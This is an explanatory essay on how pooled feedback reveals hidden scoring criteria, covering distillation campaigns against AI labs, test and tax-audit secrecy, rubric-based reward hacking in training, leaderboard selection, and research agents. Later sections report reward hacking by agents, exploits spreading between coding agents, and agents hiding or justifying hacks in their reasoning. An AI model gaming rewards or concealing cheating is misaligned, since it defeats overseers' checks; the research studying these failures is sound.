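In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic gave an example of a request that looked harmless alone and became suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

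By September it was reporting more than 151 million exchanges in three months for the Alibaba campaign alone. It had banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, but the traffic soon moved to a second pool. Google Threat Intelligence Group also reported a rise in attempts to copy models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a campaign that began in early July and tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning.

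These are companies' accusations against competitors, and outsiders can check very little of the evidence. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people at Moonshot AI without offering hard evidence. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) supports the general picture and adds that campaigns spread their requests over several providers, so each provider sees only a part. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other laboratories, so the measurers have begun to pool information too.

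OpenAI now bans whole networks, totaling thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. Even a 99% cut to a campaign of 151 million exchanges would still leave 1.5 million, about ten times the roughly 150,000 that the February report attributed in total to one of the three laboratories.

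Large-scale bans also affect innocent people. 机器之心 collected unconfirmed complaints from users who said they had lost accounts they used only for themselves. Khilar cites a provider's claim that its classifiers have a false-positive rate below 0.1%. At 0.1%, a service with 100,000 honest accounts would wrongly ban 100 of them, twice the 50 accounts in the simulated campaign.

### Lawsuits, registration and disclosure

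Test makers can sue people who copy their questions, as the Kaplan settlement shows. Copyright protects a question's wording but not its topic, so a company may teach what it has learned about a test as long as it does not reproduce the questions. Copyright also does not protect facts, such as an audit threshold. Test makers have candidates sign a promise not to repeat questions, but a website that publishes them usually has not signed one.

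Tax law mostly regulates what advisers do with their knowledge. Anyone paid to prepare American federal returns must have an identification number and put it on every return they prepare. A preparer who understates a client's tax by taking an unreasonable position owes a penalty of at least $1,000, or at least $5,000 if the conduct was wilful or reckless. In 2014 an appeals court stopped the IRS from requiring all preparers to pass a competence test.

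None of this prevents a preparer from comparing clients' audits. The closest restriction is a Treasury rule for professionals who represent taxpayers before the IRS. When they give written tax advice, they may not consider the chance that the return won't be audited. If an adviser mentions the odds only in conversation, there is no document to enforce the rule against.

Promoters of tax schemes face stricter duties. In the United States, advisers on certain kinds of transaction must report them to the IRS, keep a list of the clients involved, and hand it over within 20 business days of a request. The penalty for missing that deadline is $10,000 a day. The European Union has required intermediaries to report certain cross-border schemes since 2020.

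A client list lets an authority trace a whole pool from one audited client, and a larger pool is more likely to include one. Suppose a promoter sells one scheme to 300 people, each with a 1.7% chance of an audit in a given year. The chance that the authority audits at least one of them is 1 − 0.983³⁰⁰, or about 99%, compared with about 40% for 30 clients. If that audit uncovers the scheme, the authority can use the list to identify the other 299.

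AI companies are starting to regulate intermediaries by contract. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's usage policies, introduced on 20 November 2026, require businesses that pass on access to its models to get approval.

### Inspecting the intermediary

Registration also lets a measurer inspect many clients through a single intermediary. The sole proprietors in the first Italian study shared only 84,185 accountants, and the agency can use its records to compare audit results across accountants.

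Battaglini and colleagues found evidence that it uses this information. Taxpayers were more likely to be audited if earlier audits had found many evaders among their accountant's clients. When the share of evaders was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between accountants, a return's chance of being audited in any one year rose by about 8%, from roughly 0.37% to about 0.40%.

The researchers controlled for the taxpayer's region, the size and age of the business, and the agency's own checks on reported income. A senior official confirmed that these were the right variables but did not comment on the estimates. The agency might still have chosen some of these taxpayers for reasons missing from the data.

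The adjustment is small compared with how strongly an accountant's record seems to predict a client's evasion. When the same accountant's other clients had hidden one standard deviation more of their income, a taxpayer's evasion was about 27% higher than average. The agency's policy also had not stopped the sorting described earlier.

One reason for caution is that the agency, too, has few audits to learn from. About half of all audits found evasion. Suppose four of an accountant's clients were audited and three had evaded. An average accountant would have a record at least that bad about a third of the time. Fifteen evaders in 20 audits would be much stronger evidence, because an average accountant would do that badly less than 3% of the time.

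Large accountants provide more evidence, but the study found that their clients were less likely to be audited. The study suggests that large practices have more reputation to lose by supporting evasion. That may be a good reason to expect less evasion from them, but they can also learn the most about the audit rule.

Choosing whom to inspect based on their accountant can be unfair. An honest shopkeeper may be audited because of what the accountant's other clients did, and would have no way to know about those clients' records before choosing the accountant.

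### Groups without a firm, and fair criticism

Demanding client lists and filing lawsuits work only when an organization does the pooling. ETS could sue Kaplan, but it responded to the East Asian websites by returning to paper tests. Uber drivers who compare experiences online have no client list to hand over. A measurer could punish individual participants, but most contribute only a few fragments of information and many live outside its jurisdiction.

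A broad ban on sharing would also protect bad measures. In 1981 Daniel Lowen, a Florida student, showed that the official answer to a question about pyramids was wrong, and ETS raised about 240,000 scores. Kaplan found a trick that made a whole series of GRE pattern questions useless. The OpenSCHUFA project needed pooled data to examine a secret credit score, because nobody can tell from one score whether a formula treats a group unfairly.

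A narrower ban could stop candidates from discussing a question only until the test maker retires it. Until then, candidates would also need a way to challenge the question in confidence, preferably with someone other than the test maker. Neither solution works as well for a scoring formula that a measurer keeps for years, because critics would have to wait until the formula no longer affected anyone.

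### Which defences survive a larger pool

The table ranks the defences only by how much each gains or loses as a pool grows, from the largest gain to the largest loss. A defence near the top may still be too unfair or expensive to use.

| Defence | If the pool grows tenfold | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting intermediaries and client lists | One inspection reaches ten times as many clients | Honest clients attract suspicion; informal groups have no list |
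| Looking for cooperating accounts | Easier if the pool's share of all accounts rises too | Fails at small shares; honest groups look similar |
| Purely random selection | No change | The measurer checks many people it has no reason to suspect |
| Delay | No change | People repeat mistakes and wait to correct them |
| Individually varied criteria | The pool learns the common part faster, but not each client's own part | Equal cases get different results |
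| Noise | The noise has to be about three times as large | More wrong decisions or false scores |
| Refresh | The measurer has to change the criteria about ten times as often | New questions or rules, and less predictability |
| Coarse results | The pool more than makes up for a sevenfold loss of information | People learn less about their own results |
| A cap on each party | The cap has to be a tenth as high | Honest users run out first |

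Noise ranks above refresh only because noise needs to grow more slowly. Raising the noise from 10 points to 32 would fail the candidate who deserves 65 about 44% of the time, and few measurers could defend that failure rate.

Delay and refresh are much more effective together than apart, provided that the rule changes substantially before the authority judges a return. A test maker can't combine them this way, because a candidate can share a question within minutes and someone else can use it the next day.

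## AI training runs and agent groups as pools of feedback

A training run gets feedback even sooner than test candidates who swap questions, and gets far more of it. In the science experiment in *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues went through 29,418 prompts about 1.3 times and sampled 16 answers per prompt each time, so the policy learned from roughly 610,000 graded answers. An adviser with 500 clients would need more than 1,200 years to see that many tax returns, and most of them would reveal almost nothing because nobody had audited them.

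### How a training run differs from an adviser

When people pool feedback, they lose information at every handover. A client may forget what the auditor asked, the adviser may remember only the most dramatic cases, and the next client may ignore the advice. In training, by contrast, every reward changes the same parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its output, so the feedback on one rollout can affect later answers to any prompt.

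Training loses information when the judge's verdicts are combined into a single reward. The science rubrics had about 27 criteria on average. With 27 criteria, the judge makes 27 yes/no decisions, but if all have equal weight, the reward can take only 28 values and so provides less than 5 bits. Separating one criterion's effect from another's requires comparing many answers. Even then, the policy may be unable to state the criterion, so a developer may have to work it out from the answers.

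An adviser can also guess a rule from a single case, while training can only reward what the policy produces. Suppose a phrase that raises the judge's score appears in one answer in a thousand. Only about 1.6% of 16-answer groups would contain it. But the science run had about 38,000 groups, so the phrase would appear in about 600 of them, and in more once training made it more common.

Unlike a tax authority dealing with advisers, an AI developer owns both the measurer and the learner. It can change the reward at any time, read every answer, and stop the run. It can also go back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before reward hacking began, whereas a tax authority cannot make advisers forget what they know. But the developer first has to notice the reward hacking, which raises the reward just as real progress does.

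### What a policy can learn from scores alone

A rubric is a hidden criterion only if the policy can't read it. Yang and colleagues describe a policy that answers the prompt and a judge that applies the rubric, but they don't mention showing the rubric to the policy. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) state that their policy received only the user's message during training.

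The researchers also measured how much reading the rubric would have helped. Given the rubric, their untrained model satisfied about 75% of it on medical prompts and 65% on science prompts. Policies trained on a cheap judge's scores never did that well without the rubric. At every checkpoint tested, showing the policy the rubric would have added at least 45 percentage points in medicine and 32 in science.

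The gap is so large partly because every prompt has its own rubric and the test used new prompts. In the earlier example of dentists with personal audit thresholds, pooling revealed the range but not any one dentist's threshold. Rubric scores similarly reveal what rubrics have in common, such as credit for clear organization, but not which facts the next rubric will require, and the policy needs some medical knowledge to supply those.

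### The Rubric Dropout experiment

Yang and colleagues trained models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using a cheap judge, GPT-4o mini, to determine the reward. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the trained model's answers to a separate set of test prompts. Sonnet's scores never affected training. It cost 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini, which made it too expensive to grade every rollout.

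On medical prompts, both judges' scores for the largest model rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. By step 600, the two scores were about 44 points apart. If the stronger judge had only been stricter, its scores would have been lower throughout but would still have risen.

The test rubrics shared no criteria with the training rubrics, so the policy must have learned patterns that satisfied this judge on rubrics in general, rather than simply memorizing a list. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

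Rubric Dropout leaves out a random part of the rubric whenever it calculates a reward. For each criterion, let w be its weight, let s be 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, and let m be 1 if the random draw keeps it and 0 if not. The reward is then

R = (m₁w₁s₁ + … + mₙwₙsₙ) ÷ (m₁w₁ + … + mₙwₙ).

Suppose a rubric has four criteria with weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1, and an answer meets the first two. The answer normally scores 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8. If the draw leaves out the first criterion, the answer scores 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6.

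All 16 answers to a prompt share one draw, because training compares them with each other. Suppose two identical answers each meet only the first three of six equally weighted criteria. If one were scored on criteria 1 to 3 and the other on criteria 4 to 6, they would get 1 and 0, and training would favour the first. With a shared draw, they get the same score.

On average, leaving out criteria doesn't change which answers come out ahead, but it makes some leads less reliable than others. Suppose one answer leads the rest because it alone meets a criterion with a weight of 4, and another leads because it meets four extra criteria with a weight of 1 each. If every criterion has a 50% chance of dropping out, both answers lead by 2 on average, but the first lead typically varies by 2 and the second by only 1. A trick that satisfies one heavy criterion therefore earns a less dependable reward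 than an answer that is better all round. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the largest model.

| Criteria left out | Medical, best score | Medical, average of steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, average of steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
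| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout hardly changed the models' best scores but reduced how far they fell afterwards. On science prompts, the ordinary model fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600, while the dropout model, which trained on half the criteria, fell 16.4. Dropout prevented only about a quarter of the decline. When the researchers extended both runs to two passes through the data, the dropout model stayed ahead.

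On medical prompts, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower average score than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of a good answer.

The medical gains are small enough to be chance. Most settings had only one run, but the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with half the criteria left out, and the two runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1%. That three-point difference is larger than the two-point medical gain in the table. The seven-point science gain is more convincing. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) later trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a different judge, and dropout also raised its scores late in training on all four benchmarks, by 1.3 to 4.2 points.

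Dropout may only slow the decline, because it never takes a common criterion out of use. Each prompt gets its own draw of criteria, so a demand for clear organization that is dropped for one prompt still counts for many others in the same step. Like exposure control in a test, the method makes each criterion appear less often but doesn't replace any.

### When criteria repeat each other

Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout further. One medical training prompt is a question about the age at which children usually get a common elbow injury. Three of its 16 criteria reward nearly the same thing, an explanation of how rare the injury becomes in older children. If dropout omits eight criteria at random, it omits all three only 10% of the time. Otherwise, at least one remains to reward the same sentence.

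Yang and colleagues measured this overlap on saved science answers. Leaving out half the criteria removed only 20% of the variation in reward, because the remaining criteria often agreed with the missing ones. The researchers therefore tried grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping each group as a unit. In the elbow example, the demand would then disappear about half the time.

Grouping raised the stronger judge's late average by 0.8 to 2.8 points in the six reported comparisons. The largest gain, for the 4-billion-parameter medical model, is somewhat suspect. The researchers trained that model twice with each method, and the gain comes from the later pair of runs. In the earlier pair, grouping did about one point worse. Averaged over both pairs, the gain is less than one point.

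Duplicate criteria also distort a rubric's balance, since five criteria on one subject can outweigh one on another. Xia and colleagues saw conciseness scores fall while the total rubric score rose. Their alternative to dropout sorts the criteria into broad dimensions, such as factual reliability and communication style, then compares answers within each dimension and gives every dimension equal influence. It clearly beat dropout on chat and science, where the original weights were more uneven, and roughly matched it on medicine.

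### Errors by the judge and gaps in the rubric

A policy can score well without giving good answers if the judge misapplies the rubric or the rubric omits something that matters. Mahmoud and colleagues tried to separate these two causes by training the same model with a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They then had three leading models from different companies check the results against the same rubrics.

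Their main measure is the share, by weight, of criteria that all three checkers rejected, counting only criteria for which the policy had just begun to get credit.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Stronger | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the weak-judge medical run, nearly two-thirds of the policy's new successes were errors by the judge. The share also rose by about 25 points for larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, much as it had with 7 billion.

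The weak judge had been much more accurate before training, when it wrongly credited about 10% of the medical criteria in the untrained model's answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why such a rate is a poor guide to what happens during training. A judge's mistakes add noise when it grades a fixed set of answers, but when its grades determine the reward, systematic mistakes reward the answers that trigger them, so training produces more of those answers.

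In most of its mistakes, the judge gave full credit for half of a two-part requirement, inferred a claim that wasn't in the answer, or accepted a related idea in place of the right one. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, of the same kinds and in almost the same proportions.

Mahmoud and colleagues also estimated how much of the rubric the policy had learned. They collected the answers it gave when shown the rubric, then compared how probable those answers were with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities are, the less the policy would gain from reading the rubric. The probabilities kept converging until the end of training with the stronger judge, but with the weak judge they stopped converging or moved apart again midway, even though the reward kept rising. At that point the policy was probably learning the judge's blind spots instead of the rubric.

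*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more direct way to study such blind spots. The researchers plant a known bias in a judge, such as a preference for answers that praise themselves, and combine its scores with those of an unbiased judge. They can then watch the policy start to exploit the bias. This is close to a controlled test of whether training can discover a hidden criterion, because the researchers already know what the criterion is.

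A stronger judge can't fill gaps in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a medical model trained using the stronger judge with the original model. The three checkers preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by about 1.1 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9.

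The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, while less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted material. Listing facts that an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong. The elbow rubric even requires an answer to use each of two medical names for the injury at least twice. An answer can meet that criterion, with no error by the judge, without being any more useful to a parent.

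### Checks that stay out of training

The stronger judge in the dropout experiment stayed secret in that training never used its scores to update the policy, so the policy got no feedback that depended on them. The judge could still fail to catch an answer that exploits the training judge's errors, because it may make the same errors.

A developer who uses the check to choose between models begins to leak information about what it rewards. Picking the best of 30 checkpoints reveals up to log₂(30) ≈ 4.9 bits. That is far less than the feedback from hundreds of thousands of graded answers, but it adds up if the developer trains another model from the winner and chooses again. Selection also makes the winner look better than it is. Yu and colleagues saved ten checkpoints per run and reported the one with the best average on 15 benchmarks, so its score probably includes some luck. They chose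 the rival method's checkpoint in the same way, which makes their comparison fairer.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* argues that using a check for misalignment to select models is much safer than training models to pass it. In the post's example, a developer has many ideas for training an AI, 90% of which would produce a misaligned model, one that doesn't pursue the goals its developer intended. Suppose a check passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Half of the models that pass are then aligned, compared with a tenth of all the models checked. If the developer trained models on the check, misaligned ones could learn to pass it, and passing would be much weaker evidence of alignment.

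The advantage depends on having a good check and some aligned models to find. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* considers a case in which 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the others. A model that passes then has only about a 2% chance of being aligned. Repeated attempts also weaken the check. If every misaligned model has an independent 10% chance of passing, a developer who tests 20 of them has an 88% chance of getting at least one through.

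A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects to treating all checks alike, because some are more useful in training and others are more useful when held back for testing. The checks a developer leaves out of training determine how well it can measure alignment afterwards.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

AI companies have been able to choose between models in this way on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested many private versions of a model and published only the score of the one they released. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it launched Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which also competes on Chatbot Arena.

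To show how much luck can affect scores, researchers entered two identical copies of a model on a leaderboard. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. The leaderboard's operator pointed out that this difference is well within chance, since the margins of error were about 20 points. But a company that can choose which score to publish benefits from that chance. If the typical error is 10 points, the best of 27 identical models will appear, on average, about 20 points better than it is.

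The size of the real effect is disputed. Singh and colleagues estimated from a simulation that testing 20 versions raises the best score by about 50 points, but elsewhere their paper gives about 100 points for ten. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that these numbers depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. It estimates the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the bias fades as new votes arrive. New votes could plausibly correct a score that was high by luck, but they don't remove what a company learns from the tests.

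Companies also receive some of the conversations and can train on them. Singh and colleagues collected 5.9% of the prompts with one private version and 19.4% with three. In a separate experiment, they raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from 0% to 70%, and its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that this benchmark uses an AI judge and 500 fixed questions, so the gain may not carry over to human votes. The experiment still suggests that a company can learn far more about a measurer's preferences by training on its data than by picking the version that scores best.

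The researchers wanted the leaderboard to publish every score and limit private versions to perhaps three at a time. By April 2026 it had done neither. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still lets companies test several versions, subject to capacity, and gives them the results privately. Pre-release scores now count as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, and a model listed before its public release must be identical to the released one. These rules address lucky early scores and swapped models, but companies can still learn from private tests, and Arena still shares conversation data with them.

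### Research agents with a shared forum

AI agents can also pool feedback without changing any parameters, by writing down what they find. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. Each worked separately but could post results on a shared forum and store code for the others. Such a group resembles a human intermediary more than a training run does, because one agent has to describe a discovery and another has to decide to use it.

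The researchers removed the correct answers from the agents' workspaces and had the agents send predictions to a remote scorer. Anthropic reports that unlimited submissions made reward hacking worse. A cap suppressed the hacks only when it allowed around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. At any practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully and the same hacks appeared. A cap can therefore fail even if nobody opens extra accounts, because agents can make up for having fewer attempts by choosing them better.

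In a larger project in August 2026, Anthropic monitored 1,601 runs by such agents and excluded about 38 (2.4%) for cheating. In some of the excluded runs, agents had resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, which is the leaderboard problem on a small scale. Anthropic tested the winning methods on a benchmark it had kept out of the search and in open-ended audits, and they still reduced the failures they were meant to fix.

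### Reward hacks that pass between agents

Once one agent has a way to cheat a test, others can copy it without receiving any feedback from the test themselves. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Duke University, examines how known exploits spread between agents, not how agents infer a secret. The researchers chose three known ways to pass a coding test without solving the problem, and taught models about the testing software through synthetic documents. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for passing, and the models began to cheat.

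Two of these models served as sources. The researchers gave another model 3, 5 or 10 passing programs that a source had written for other tasks, then asked it to solve a new problem. They counted a hack only if the new program contained one of the known exploits, passed the ordinary test and failed a stricter one. The table shows how often the model produced a hack when the programs came from the more influential source. The last column covers only tasks on which the first attempt failed and the model could try again after seeing the error report.

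| Model that saw the examples | 3 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples | 10 examples, retries after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 73.6% | 84.9% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.8% | 72.0% | 76.7% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 73.0% | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 25.2% | 40.9% | 8.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 15.7% | 17.4% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 19.2% |
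| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 24.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Cheating rises with the number of hacked examples, but each example already contains the whole exploit, so the model is not piecing together a secret. A practice that appears in ten programs may look more normal than one that appears in three. The other source's examples used a different exploit, which spread less. With ten of them, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 18.6% of the time, compared with 84.9% for the first source.

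A cheating rate near zero doesn't prove that a model is safe. Weak models may be unable to copy the exploit. GPT-5.5 almost never cheated on its first attempt but did so in about a quarter of the cases where it failed and tried again, so testing only first attempts would have missed this.

Exploits also spread through a shared memory where agents recorded their programs and results, most strongly to Qwen3-235B and Claude Opus 4.7. They could spread from one job to another. When a source model wrote plans in ordinary language instead of code, other models sometimes produced hacks while carrying out the plans.

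Hu and colleagues then set up chains in which each agent learned from the previous agent's passing programs and only the first saw the source's work. Suppose that a small share x of the passing programs are hacks. An agent that sees k of them has a chance of about kx of seeing one hack. Let θ be the chance that it then copies the hack, and u the chance that it solves a problem honestly when it has seen none. The next share of hacks among passing programs is roughly

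x × kθ ÷ u.

The share of hacks grows if kθ ÷ u is above 1, where k is the number of examples, θ is the chance of copying, and u is the fraction of problems the agent solves. With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, the share shrinks to 0.63 times its size when the agent solves 80% of the problems, but grows to 2.5 times its size when the agent solves only 20%, because hard tasks produce fewer honest solutions to dilute the hacks. In the experiments, hacks mostly faded on the full set of tasks but persisted in several chains on hard ones. In one chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, hacks became more common as the agents added increasingly persuasive comments to justify them.

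The agents' written reasoning did not reliably reveal their cheating. Of the four models the researchers trained to cheat, two almost always left the hack out of their reasoning or presented it as legitimate, and the other two did so about 30% of the time. In a separate test, one of the models could still identify the exploits as reward hacks, but described its own use of them as a way to prevent cheating.

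When the researchers asked agents to check whether their own programs really solved the problem, every model submitted fewer hacks, but most still submitted some. Separate reviewing agents blocked most hacks, and several let almost none through when the agent that wrote the program could revise rejected work. Most reviewers accepted more hacks when told that the program had passed the ordinary test. Even the reviewers that accepted almost no hacks rejected some honest solutions.

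## Whether more capable AI systems need less feedback

Training runs and groups of agents learn hidden criteria quickly because they draw on many scored attempts. A more capable system might need fewer attempts to learn the same criteria. If so, the criteria would stay secret for less time as models improved, even if measurers gave out no more feedback than before.

A learner can reduce the feedback it needs by starting with better guesses, which leave less to find out, or by choosing experiments that make each observation more informative.

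Suppose that 1,024 rules are possible and every answer is yes or no. A learner whose questions each rule out a tenth of the remaining rules needs about 66 answers to find the right one. A learner whose questions each rule out half needs ten, or five if it already knows enough about the measurer to narrow the list to 32. But the first learner would finish about as quickly as the one that needs five answers if it had 13 times as many clients. A fair test of which learner is better at inference therefore has to count the answers each one needs, not just the time it takes.

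### Black boxes with known answers

Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, tested how well language models can reverse-engineer a black box, a system that shows its inputs and outputs but not its workings. Some boxes were short programs that processed lists of numbers. Others were artificial languages with a rule such as "some number of As, then the same number of Bs". The third kind compared two baskets of goods and reported which was worth more, using a formula from economics,

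U = (a₁x₁ʳ + … + aₙxₙʳ)^(1/r),

where each x is the amount of one good, each a is its weight and r controls how easily one good can replace another. This is the closest of the three to a secret score, because the model had to work out the weights from the comparisons.

The researchers gave the main model, GPT-4o (2024), between 2 and 100 random observations and compared it with a Bayesian learner, a program that assigns a starting probability to each candidate rule and updates the probabilities as evidence arrives. The true rule was always among the Bayesian learner's candidates, an advantage that no tax adviser has.

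On the programs and languages, GPT-4o started ahead of the Bayesian learner, perhaps because it had seen similar rules in its training data. But it stopped improving after about ten observations, so most of the feedback did not help it, while the Bayesian learner kept improving.

GPT-4o did better when it could choose its own queries after seeing ten random observations, and it kept improving on all three kinds of box. To find out why, the researchers gave GPT-4o a finished record of the same queries and answers, and it did worse than when it had chosen the queries itself. The queries were also not consistently more informative to the Bayesian learner. They seem to have helped GPT-4o largely because they tested what it believed at the time.

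Another model, Llama 3.3, also gained less from GPT-4o's record than from its own queries. Pooling may therefore help AI agents less than expected from the number of observations they share. However, the record left out GPT-4o's written analysis, which agents on a shared forum could post along with their results.

Prior knowledge could also mislead. The researchers examined 20 failures on the programs and found that GPT-4o had invented an overly complicated rule in 17 of them. In 16 of 20 failures on the equation, it had neglected the evidence.

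These results are old by AI standards. Even in the same study, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, showed signs that it kept learning from random observations, although it was not much better overall.

### Secret rules that change without notice

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, October 2026) is a closer match to real measurers. It put agents in invented jobs in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. In each case, the agent saw several facts and chose one of four actions, from mildest to strongest. A secret rule determined which action was best. Some rules were weighted sums, some required every relevant fact to pass a threshold, some required only one to pass, and some checked the facts in order of priority. The agents knew these four types of rule but not which one applied or which facts mattered.

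Before each batch of graded cases, an agent could make up its own cases, called probes, and see how well each action would have done. Partway through, the rule changed without notice. The score is 0% for choosing at random and 100% for always choosing the best action.

| Model | Different probes per task | Score | Success at identifying what changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88 | 67% | 64% |
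| GPT-6 Sol | 99 | 62% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 113 | 53% | 45% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42 | 38% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23 | 35% | 10% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 13 | 21% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 | 12% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 8% | 6% |

Gemini scored 14 points higher than DeepSeek with 22% fewer probes, so it gained more from each one. But the three best models made far more probes than the other five, and the table alone can't show whether they did better because they had more feedback or because they used it better.

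Wang and colleagues forced agents to probe before every batch. The average number of probes rose from about 34 to 54, and the average score fell by two points. In another version, agents could keep a record of the graded cases, which they normally lost after each batch, and scores rose by about nine points on average. More feedback therefore helped when it came from the graded cases but not when the agents had to think of more probes themselves. The researchers conclude that agents are probably bad at choosing informative probes, though they didn't measure probe quality directly.

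The models also tended to learn only part of the rule. About 95% of the facts Gemini named as relevant really were, but it missed a third of the relevant facts.

The agents did much worse after the rule changed. Each change replaced one relevant fact and reversed the effect of another. The six models that had learned something lost 27 points on average in the next batch, and at the end they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level. In 36% of the tasks that allowed the comparison, agents described the same rule before and after the change. They found reversals harder to notice than replacements, but few measurers could use reversals as a defence. For example, a tax authority can't start treating suspiciously large deductions as a sign of honesty.

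The benchmark left out GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, so its scores may understate what AI could do that month. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports a similar weakness in seven other models, which discovered few of the formulas hidden in its tasks but did better when the researchers imposed a strategy for exploring. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) proposes having a language model suggest possible rules and using Bayesian calculations to weigh them against the evidence and help choose the next experiment. This approach could combine GPT-4o's early lead with the Bayesian learner's steady progress.

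### Games without instructions

The strongest evidence that capable models need little feedback comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, presses a few keys or clicks on a cell, and must work out the rules and the goal.

The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how the score counts actions. Ten people try each game, and the number of actions taken by roughly the median successful player on a level becomes the human baseline, h. If an AI system takes a actions, its score for the level is

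(h ÷ a)²,

with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. A system that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels count for nothing. Reasoning between moves is free, so the score measures how much feedback a system needs from the game, not how much it has to compute.

In March 2026 the best frontier model scored 0.5%. Scores below 1% mean the models finished hardly any levels, because the testers stop a system at five times the human number of actions, and finishing a level at that limit still earns about 4%. The 0.5% score therefore doesn't mean that the model learned the rules with 14 times as many actions as a person, as the formula might suggest.

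By September, GPT-6 Astra was scoring 99.9% on one setup. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 52% fewer on average. ARC Prize found that once a model understands how a game works, it is usually about as efficient as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even after they could solve the games.

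The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% in November on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The 70.3% could mean that the model finished every level with about 19% more actions than the baseline, or that it played most levels efficiently and failed the others.

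The standard setup keeps only the notes the model chooses to write, while the adapted one also keeps its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that the same kind of change raised an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. Better memory lets a model use more of the feedback it has already received.

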